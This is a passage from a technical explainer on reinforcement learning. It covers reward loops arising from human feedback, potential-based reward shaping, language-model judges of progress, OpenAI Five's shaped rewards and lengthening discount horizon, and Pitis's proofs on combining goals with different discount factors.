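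Feedback from people can also create loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents whose trainers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. People tend to give more praise than criticism. Of 46 trainers in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive reward than negative in total, and the other gave equal amounts. An agent can therefore often find a loop that earns positive reward on every round, while reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward.

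Knox and Stone tested this with 19 models of human reward, each learned from a person who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. They used each model to train new agents with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps with all 19 models, which was the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18. The agents generally collected more predicted human reward when they did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went in circles.

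The trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward, so their feedback might have suited only short-sighted agents. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained a robot in a grid world, with the robot's discount factor γ fixed throughout. Success rates were still lower at higher values of γ, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Knox and Stone concluded that γ = 0 worked best in tasks of this kind. But an agent with γ = 0 needs feedback on how to act at each point, and it can't use a reward for reaching the goal to work out a better route.

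Knox and Stone (2014) found that patient agents could learn successfully if the task continued after the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer cuts off later rewards. If a new race followed each finish in the invented example, a boat with γ = 0.999 could earn 50 points every 30 steps, for a return of 1,641, while circling would still return 298.

### Hints that do not reward loops

An agent rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to get there even once. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around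 the starting point. It gained reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem using four positions in a row leading to a goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The table compares two ways of adding hints to the moves between positions.

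| | No hints | +3 for moving forward | +3 forward, −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Each extra step forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

In the middle column, every extra step forward and back earns a point, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. In the last column, the hints cancel out whenever the agent returns to where it was, so going back and forth loses the agent 2 points, as it did without hints.

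In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this idea into the potential-based shaping mentioned in the previous section, which adds F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The potential Φ is usually higher for states closer to the goal.

If Φ₀ is the potential of the first state, Φ₁ that of the second and so on, the hints over the first three steps add up to

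(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

All the potentials in between cancel. Over an endless run with γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, which leaves −Φ₀. If episodes end, a final potential of zero gives the same result. The hints therefore change the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Likewise, in any state s, the hints lower the value of every action by Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

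Without discounting, the hints around any loop add up to zero, because the loop starts and ends at the same potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that with discounting, a loop may earn some reward from the hints but still can't increase the return. For example, with γ = 0.99, a 10-step loop from a state with potential −10 earns about 0.96 from the hints. But every policy that continues forever from that state earns a total of 10 from them, so looping only changes when the agent receives it.

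The γ in the formula has to match the agent's discount factor. For example, suppose a boat with γ = 0.99 is one step from the finish, at a potential of 90. Finishing earns 50 and leads to an end state with potential 0, so its return with the hint is 50 − 90 = −40. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula, each step of waiting earns a hint of 90 − 90 = 0, so the boat does better by waiting forever. With γ included, each step of waiting earns 0.99 × 90 − 90 = −0.9, for a discounted total of −90. Finishing is then better by 50 points, as it was without hints.

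Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of hint based on moves between states could make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs further assumptions about the environment to rule this out. They traced several known failures of reward shaping to hints that were not potential-based.

The theorem does not cover how quickly the agent will learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for algorithms that estimate the return from each action in each state, potential-based hints affect learning in the same way as adding each state's potential to the initial estimates. An ideal potential would be the return that the best policy gets from each state. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of 0 and all worse actions less than 0, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead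 would choose correctly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best policy remains the same.

### Language models as judges of progress

Choosing a good potential is hard when the task is complicated, so researchers have started to use language models for this. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated environments where tasks take many steps. They used one successful expert run of each task to define a series of milestones with values from 0 to 1. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then judged which milestone the agent had reached, and that milestone's value served as the potential. In tests of these judgements, the model chose the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

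The hint at each step follows Ng and colleagues' formula, but their guarantee does not hold because Zhao and colleagues add up the rewards using a lower discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The intermediate potentials then no longer cancel. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, an agent that reaches a milestone worth 0.3 and loses it on the next step gets 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.03. Keeping the milestone is worth more, so this loop is not a good strategy, but the theorem does not rule out other harmful changes.

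Zhao and colleagues made this change deliberately. They wanted the return to distinguish between attempts that have the same outcome but progress differently, and full cancellation would have removed the intermediate potentials from the return. In all six combinations of model and environment, their method's success rate was between 3.13 and 8.33 percentage points higher than that of GRPO trained only on final outcomes. Success meant completing the task, so the gains were not just higher scores from the judge. But the comparison was with training that used no hints, so it doesn't show that giving up the guarantee helped.

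*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also gives up the guarantee, on the grounds that the true potentials are unknown in complex environments. But the theorem doesn't require true potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the exact formula and sets the potential of every end state to zero. If the vision language model misjudges the agent's progress, learning may be slower, but the best policy stays the same.

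### When the original reward is wrong

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as shaping rewards that changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. This explanation requires an underlying reward for finishing the race. According to Clark and Amodei, however, the score came from the targets. If the designer had only replaced those points with potential-based hints, every policy would have had the same return from the starting state, whether or not the boat finished the race. The designer would also have needed to add a reward for finishing.

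Adding potential-based hints to the existing score would not have helped either. In the invented race with γ = 0.999, if the potential rises from −100 at the start to 0 at the finish, the hints add 100 points to both returns, making circling worth 398 and finishing 149. The boat may learn more quickly how to follow the course, but circling is still about 250 points better.

The solution in the miniature boat race is to reward clockwise movement and penalise counter-clockwise movement by the same amount, so that stepping on and off an arrow tile earns nothing overall. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* trained ten agents on a true return of this kind, and they behaved as intended. This was possible because the designers of the miniature race could define progress exactly. Clark and Amodei observe that specifying exactly what an agent should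 do is often difficult or infeasible, which is why designers use proxies.

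## OpenAI Five and the lengthening of an agent's horizon

In April 2019 OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, the computer game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning for ten months, and over that time lengthened its effective horizon from one minute of play to fourteen. The published record of the project is unusually detailed and includes the reward values, the discount factors and some of the mistakes.

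In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Heroes collect gold and experience to become stronger, and they knock down the towers that protect the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five picked an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game, whereas a chess game lasts about 80 moves. Five copies of the same neural network controlled the five heroes. The network learned by playing against itself and, in a fifth of the games, against older versions.

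Winning at Dota 2 is easy to specify exactly, unlike good driving in a boat race. But it is hard to tell from a single score after 20,000 steps which actions helped. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) therefore used a proxy reward that also scored progress during the game.

### Rewards on the way to a win

These are the main rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who earns it |
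|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
| Taking all the ancient's health | 5 | Whole team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, so the −0.6 reward for the kill itself reduces the total without making it negative.

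A barracks earns more than a win in this table, but its reward shrinks as the game goes on. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes become much stronger over time, so the late game produces more reward, and training would otherwise have concentrated on it. After 40 minutes, a barracks is worth 0.78, while a win is still worth 5. This scaling also acts as extra discounting, because the same tower earns less the later it falls. An agent with a 14-minute horizon therefore weighs future towers and gold as if its horizon were about 8 minutes.

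They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that equal gains cancelled out. OpenAI (2018) explained in an early post on the project that this stops the agents from finding situations where both sides gain. Otherwise, two teams could have left each other alone and collected gold, earning rewards for as long as the game lasted, much like the boat in the lagoon.

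Team members chose the reward weights once, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor adjustments later. They modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after losing the gold, so it can earn the same reward again by collecting more. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went in circles because of a similar asymmetry.

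An agent can learn to play without these extra rewards, but more slowly. Berner and colleagues trained one version only on wins and losses, with a horizon of an hour. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. OpenAI reported that in an earlier one-against-one version of the game, training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and reached a lower skill level.

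The extra rewards could also hide possible improvements. While investigating a technical fault, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it left the total shaped reward about the same. The version that first beat amateur teams had even trained with an unnoticed bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25.

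### Sharing rewards within the team

If each hero earned only its own rewards, it might take gold that a teammate could use better. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ, which runs from 0 to 1:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. Now suppose a hero gives up 3 points so that a teammate gains 5. The team gains 2, but the hero's final reward rises only if τ is above about 0.88.

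The designers wanted τ = 1, since a team wins or loses together, but the main training run started at 0.3 and raised τ gradually. When heroes share all their rewards, each one's reward depends heavily on what the other four do, which makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped. In short test runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the start, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

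The timing of such changes may matter too. In a second training run, called Rerun, the agents got worse when they began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. The first run did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this is because they added the item to that run only after τ had reached 1.

### From one minute to fourteen

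They treated the discount factor in much the same way, starting with a value that made learning easier and moving towards one that suited the game better. To express the horizon in game time, they multiplied the effective horizon in steps by the length of a step:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T, the time between two actions, is 0.133 seconds. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the final value of γ was 1 − 1/6300. This gives a horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 840 seconds (14 minutes). They explain that such a high value shifts weight from short-term gains, such as gold and kills, to destroying towers and winning.

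| Effective horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | 0.005% | Practically 0 | Start of the main run |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 3.6% | 0.00003% | Start of Rerun |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 19% | 0.06% | End of Rerun |
| 14 minutes | 0.9998 | 49% | 4% | End of the main run |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 85% | 47% | Training on wins and losses only |

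At the start of a 45-minute game, the reward for winning had almost no direct influence on an agent with a three-minute horizon. Such an agent could learn to play for a win only because earning nearer rewards, such as those for towers and gold, made winning more likely.

A longer horizon can reverse a choice between those nearer rewards as well. Suppose a hero can either collect 100 gold now, for 0.6, or help to destroy a tower worth 3 in five minutes. With a three-minute horizon, the tower is worth 0.57 now, so the gold is slightly better. With a six-minute horizon, the tower is worth 1.30. (Scaling the rewards by game time would lower the value of the tower somewhat, but the choice would still change.)

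These horizons were long for their time. In June 2018, OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second. Many researchers, including some at OpenAI, had expected long games to require a fundamentally new method, such as one that plans in larger units than single actions, but OpenAI Five learned to play without one.

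Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with several different horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. They measured how often each new version beat the agent they had started from. Longer horizons led to higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, but each further increase helped less. Because one version kept the old horizon, extra training alone cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not show what would happen if training began with a long horizon, because they deliberately chose an agent that was already good enough to benefit from one.

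The last increase in the main run's horizon, from 6 to 14 minutes, may not have been necessary. Rerun used the final version of the code from the start and kept its horizon at or below 6 minutes, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues count the increase among the changes that turned out not to be important. They still expected Rerun to improve, partly because they had not yet raised its horizon to the final value.

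A 14-minute horizon also does not mean that the agent made 14-minute plans. Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's internal state. In one game against the champions, these networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. The researchers found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and events could be predicted earlier from versions of the agent with more training. But the method was not suited to finding much longer plans, because the training signal for the predictors faded over about two minutes.

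### How the playing style changed

Early in training, OpenAI Five tended to fight in large groups rather than collect resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early. If the other team avoided fights, OpenAI Five fell behind and could not recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes. Later in training, it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when it was behind it avoided fights and collected gold. Even the final version used items and powerful abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

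One might expect a longer horizon to cause the move from early fights to building up resources, but Berner and colleagues think the shaped rewards probably influenced the style as well. Team spirit also rose during the same months, the network grew from about 43 million to 158 million parameters, and the game changed several times. The experiment that varied only the horizon measured win rates, not playing style.

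It is also hard to tell from an agent's style of play how far ahead it is looking. In 2018, OpenAI took the agents' habit of grouping up to attack towers as a sign of long-term thinking, because the heroes gave up gold to do it. Yet Berner and colleagues describe early group fights as a failure to build up resources for later. At one stage, the agents learned to move along a single path as a group of five, which earned more in the short term but less in the long term because they lost the resources on the other paths. In response, the designers assigned heroes to particular paths during training and penalised them for leaving, but a later test found that this made little difference.

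### Why training starts with a short horizon

Even if a long horizon is better in the end, one problem with using it from the start is the noise in distant rewards, mentioned in the first section. If the random variation in reward is the same size at every step and independent between steps, the variance of the return is proportional to 1 / (1 − γ²). This variance is 14 times as large with a 14-minute horizon as with a one-minute horizon, so the agent needs about 14 times as many examples to detect the same small benefit.

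Another problem is that the agent has to learn partly from its own estimates. OpenAI Five sent its experience for processing in segments of about 34 seconds to keep the data current. Training could use the actual rewards within each segment, but relied on the network's estimate of the return after it. With a one-minute horizon, 57% of the total weight on rewards lies beyond the segment, and with a 14-minute horizon, 96% does. Errors in the estimates feed into the next round of learning and can make it unstable.

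A long horizon can also make an agent rely too much on an inaccurate model of its environment. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied this problem in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), using agents that estimate from limited data what each action leads to and then choose the best policy according to that estimate. They attribute the problem to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data. With γ = 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (apart from ties), whatever the actions lead to. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the actions lead to. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could be optimal if the rewards differ between states. With so many candidates, one may look best only because of errors in the model.

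They also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose. Let γₑ be the discount factor by which the designer judges the result, and γ the possibly lower one that the agent uses to plan. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, Π the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning with γ instead of γₑ, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term comes from errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1 / (1 − γ)² by 100, so keeping the second term the same takes at least 10,000 times as much data.

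This is a worst-case limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But experiments in 1,000 randomly generated environments followed the same pattern. Although Jiang and colleagues evaluated the results using γₑ = 0.99, the best γ for planning was on average well below that, and it rose with the amount of data.

OpenAI Five did not plan with a model of this kind, but Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in agents that estimate returns directly. For several common algorithms, they proved that lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty for large estimates, provided that the designer also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty is λV², where V is the estimated return and

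λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ.

For example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.05. The penalty shrinks all estimates towards zero, which reduces the influence of chance variations in the data.

They then trained simulated robots on limited data and measured their total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with less data, lower values were generally better. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered some states much more than others. These results fit OpenAI's approach of raising γ during training. OpenAI Five also had far more data, with up to about three million steps in each batch, which may be why such long horizons worked.

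### A learning device or a statement of what is wanted

Jiang and colleagues call γₑ the evaluation discount factor and γ the guidance discount factor. The evaluation discount factor is part of what the designer wants, while the guidance discount factor is only a means of finding a good policy, so the designer can change it if another value works better.

OpenAI wanted a program with the highest possible chance of winning, and did not mind whether a win took 20 minutes or 50. The discount factor for evaluation was therefore 1, with a reward only for winning. All the values in the table above were used to help the program learn, and raising γ did not change OpenAI's aim.

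One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the designer would do with unlimited data and computing power. If γ was lowered only to make learning easier, the designer would then raise it to the evaluation value. But more data is no reason to change γ if it represents a real risk of breaking down, the designer's wish for quick results, or a horizon deliberately kept short for safety.

The training algorithm treats both kinds of discount factor alike. If γ gives a three-minute horizon, the hero in the earlier example does best by taking the gold instead of the tower, even if the designer chose that horizon only to make learning stable. Training it longer at the same γ would make it take the gold more reliably. A designer who starts with a low γ for convenience therefore needs to raise it later or find another way to reduce noise. Amit and colleagues tested a standard alternative, a penalty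 on the size of the network's weights. It worked about as well as a lower γ in small problems, but in the robot tasks it was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

### Large and adaptive discount factors

The highest usable γ also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly changing and recombining candidate solutions. The agents chose how many candidates to try in each round. Because some searches took much longer than others, the usual discounting made the results worse. An agent that learned by estimating the return of each action did well with γ = 1, but PPO had too much variance. OpenAI had used PPO with a one-hour horizon, though with far more computing power, so PPO's difficulty with long horizons probably depends on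 the task and the amount of data.

Designers can also reduce the number of steps in a task without making the agent more short-sighted. OpenAI Five acted only on every fourth frame, so its 14-minute horizon covered 6,300 steps instead of 25,200. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents by combining several actions into one or dividing a task into subgoals. Both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training.

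Other researchers let the agent adjust its own discount factor, γ. This requires a fixed standard for judging γ, because the agent can't find the best value just by comparing discounted returns. If all rewards are positive, a higher γ always gives a larger return for the same behaviour. Choosing the γ that makes returns easiest to predict would tend to favour very low values instead.

Samiei and colleagues, whose experiments with scattered rewards appeared in the first section, judged performance by the undiscounted return. They trained ten sets of estimates, each with its own discount factor, and a small network that learned how much weight to give each set in each state. The agent then faced three grid tasks in turn. One was again collecting scattered rewards, which favoured fairly short horizons. The best single horizon was anywhere from 32 to 512 steps for reaching a goal past patches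 of lava, and 128 steps for finding a large prize before it disappeared and then collecting smaller ones.

The agent adapted to each new task and did about as well as with the best single discount factor. In the last task, it always got the large prize, worth 36 of the 40 available points, but collected the rest less reliably. In five runs, it gave most weight to discount factors that were not the best for that task. The method saves the designer from choosing one value in advance, but so far only in small grid worlds and with results that vary from run to run.

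*AdaGamma* (2026) instead learns a separate discount factor for each state. Letting the agent learn these values without further constraint led to degenerate results, so the method adds a training objective that keeps them consistent with the returns. It worked with PPO and another common algorithm, and gave positive results in a four-week trial at the Chinese delivery company JD Logistics. But discount factors that vary between states are harder to interpret than a single γ, because they multiply along the agent's path. A value near 0 in one state would remove almost all the weight from everything that follows, even if every other value were close to 1.

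## One agent serving goals with different time preferences

OpenAI could treat its discount factor as a learning device because the team's only aim was to win. An agent that serves several goals may have to combine several discount factors, each reflecting a real preference. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. Pitis proves that, in general, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent the wishes of both.

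Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and the robot gives them equal weight. The table shows how much a reward of 1 is worth to each of them after a delay.

| Delay (steps) | Alice | Bob | Average | Share of the previous step's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 81% |
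| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 90% |

The percentage in the last column rises towards 90%, because distant rewards mean almost nothing to Bob and only Alice's discount factor still matters. With a single discount factor, the percentage would be the same in every row.

Suppose the robot must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.35 one step later. The later reward is worth 1.35 × 0.7 = 0.945, so the robot takes the 1. If the same choice lies two steps ahead, the rewards are worth 0.53 and 1.35 × 0.427 = 0.576, so the robot plans to wait for the larger one. But if it starts again with equal weights when the time comes, it takes the 1. Reversing a plan in this way, without learning anything new, is called time inconsistency.

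People and animals show similar reversals, which researchers often describe with hyperbolic discounting. The weight of a reward after t steps is 1 / (1 + ct), where c sets how steeply the weight falls. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that with c = 1, the first step of delay halves the value of a reward, while the tenth removes only an eleventh of what remains. Someone who discounts this way prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. The preference switches when the smaller sum is nine days away.

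A hyperbolic discount curve can also come from combining goals that each have a constant discount factor. If a large number of equally weighted goals have discount factors spaced evenly between 0 and 1, their average weight after t steps is 1 / (1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with c = 1. An agent's hyperbolic curve therefore doesn't show that any one of its goals is inconsistent.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent either more or less patient than exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues compare it with γ = 0.8 in a small grid world. An agent that cares only about average reward can get 20 after one step or 35 after three. It waits for the 35 with γ = 0.8, but takes the 20 with hyperbolic discounting. A risk-averse agent in the same grid chooses a target at step 5 with γ = 0.8, but a safer one at step 9 with hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward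 at step 9 keeps 60% of the weight of one at step 5, compared with 41% for γ = 0.8.

### Putting off work forever

Pitis uses an agent that chooses between work and play at every step to show how much harm time inconsistency can do. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

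| Plan | Total return |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. From today, playing today is worth 0.5 and working today 0.3, but playing tomorrow is worth only 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27. When tomorrow comes, however, the agent repeats the calculation with that day as today, and plays again. It therefore always plays, which has the lowest return of the four plans.

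An agent may also foresee that it will change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its own discounting is inconsistent. In the work example, an agent with this foresight still plays every day if its later choices do not depend on today's, because playing today earns 0.2 more than working, whatever those later choices are. It does better if it expects to keep working until it first plays, and to play forever after that. Playing today then gives a return of 1, and working gives 3. But the agent can follow this rule only if it remembers whether it has played before.

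### Deriving a discount factor from preferences

Pitis's theorem builds on an earlier result about agents with a single goal. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis starts with an agent's preferences and asks what kind of reward and discounting they imply. The agent compares prospects, each consisting of a starting state and the policy the agent follows from there. Its preferences satisfy seven axioms:

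- **Asymmetry:** it never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Negative transitivity:** if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.
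- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies are equally good if they produce the same behaviour from the starting state, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks its options for later in the same way before an action and just after it.
- **Horizon continuity:** following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the first plan forever, as n grows.

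The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that numbers called utilities can represent the preferences, with the value of a gamble equal to the average utility of its outcomes. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Now consider one action in one state. The agent has a utility for each later plan as seen before the action, and another as seen just after it. By dynamic consistency, both sets of utilities represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their zero point and unit. Two constants therefore convert one into the other:

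value before = R(state, action) + γ(state, action) × expected value after

R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. If two plans differ in value by 10 points just after an action and by 9 just before it, then γ = 0.9 for that action. The axioms don't require γ to be the same for every action. It can even be above 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis gives an example that no fixed discount factor fits. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. If γ is fixed and the rewards are chosen to match the utilities of the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path gets a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The original utilities still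 satisfy all seven axioms.

A designer with a single goal may still be able to use a fixed γ. Pitis proves that some choice of rewards will then give the optimal policy its correct utility in every state, although it may give worse policies incorrect utilities. But the designer must already know the optimal utilities to choose those rewards.

### Why two discount factors do not merge

For several goals, Pitis (2023) requires each person's preferences and the robot's combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. Another axiom, Pareto indifference, requires the robot to be indifferent between two prospects if Alice and Bob both are. Two technical conditions require that the method work for any preferences Alice and Bob might have, and that both of them have some influence.

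A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the robot's utility must then be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. Pitis proves that this is impossible if Alice and Bob can have different discount factors.

The proof compares plans that matter to either Alice or Bob, but not both. Suppose the robot is about to take an action, after which it can follow plan A, B or C. Just after the action, Alice rates these plans at 10, 4 and 0, while Bob rates them at 0, 5 and 10.

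- **Only Bob cares:** a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C is worth 4 to Alice, the same as B. It is worth 6 to Bob, or 1 more than B. Seen from before the action, Bob's difference shrinks to 0.5 and Alice's stays at 0. The robot's combined discount factor for this action must therefore be 0.5.
- **Only Alice cares:** a gamble with equal chances of A and C is worth 5 to Bob, the same as B. It is worth 5 to Alice, or 1 more than B. Seen from before the action, her difference shrinks to 0.9, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9.

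Both comparisons concern the same action in the same state, so the robot would need two discount factors at once. A compromise such as 0.7 would be wrong in both cases. In general, if the differences are D₁ and D₂ and the weights w₁ and w₂, the combined discount factor γ has to satisfy

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂) = w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

for all possible differences. This requires γ = γ₁ = γ₂. If Alice and Bob have the same discount factor, adding their rewards works. Researchers who combine tasks often assume equal discount factors, and Pitis notes that they have done so without justification.

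Replacing both people's discount factors with an objectively correct one would avoid the problem, but Pitis leaves open whether one exists. The proof also assumes that the robot evaluates everyone's preferences with the same probabilities, although Alice and Bob might disagree about what is likely to happen.

### What the agent has to remember

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on what has happened so far. After every step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. In the choice between 1 and 1.35, the weights after two steps are in the ratio 0.81 to 0.25, so Alice has about 76% of the total and Bob 24%. Waiting is now worth

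1.35 × (0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5) ≈ 1.09,

so the robot carries out its plan and waits. In the work example, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works.

The agent needs to remember only one number for each goal, the discounting accumulated so far, rather than its past rewards. If every discount factor is constant, a count of the steps since the start is enough. If the discount factors vary between states or actions, the numbers also depend on which states the agent visited and which actions it took. Once the designer adds these numbers to the state, the reward depends only on this larger state.

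OpenAI Five also combined two discounts, since its rewards for towers and gold shrank as the game went on while its reward for winning did not. This did not by itself cause preference reversals, because the shrinking depended on time since the start of the game and did not restart at each decision.

Moghimi and colleagues found that this kind of consistency also improves learning. The earlier method in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* combines estimates for many discount factors, but its policy doesn't depend on how much time has passed. Their method lets the policy depend on time, so a plan that is best at the start stays best later. It learned faster and reached higher returns in a simple test, and did better on Atari games.

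Pitis's result doesn't determine the combined discount factor. The designer could, for example, use the highest individual factor or rescale the weights so that they always add up to 1. Pitis regards the choice as a question about values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Letting later preferences count

Remembering the original weights makes the robot consistent, but it also means the robot always follows the trade-off it made at the start, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. After ten steps, Bob's share of the total weight is only about 0.3%, and the robot applies that weight even if Bob cares a great deal about what it does that day.

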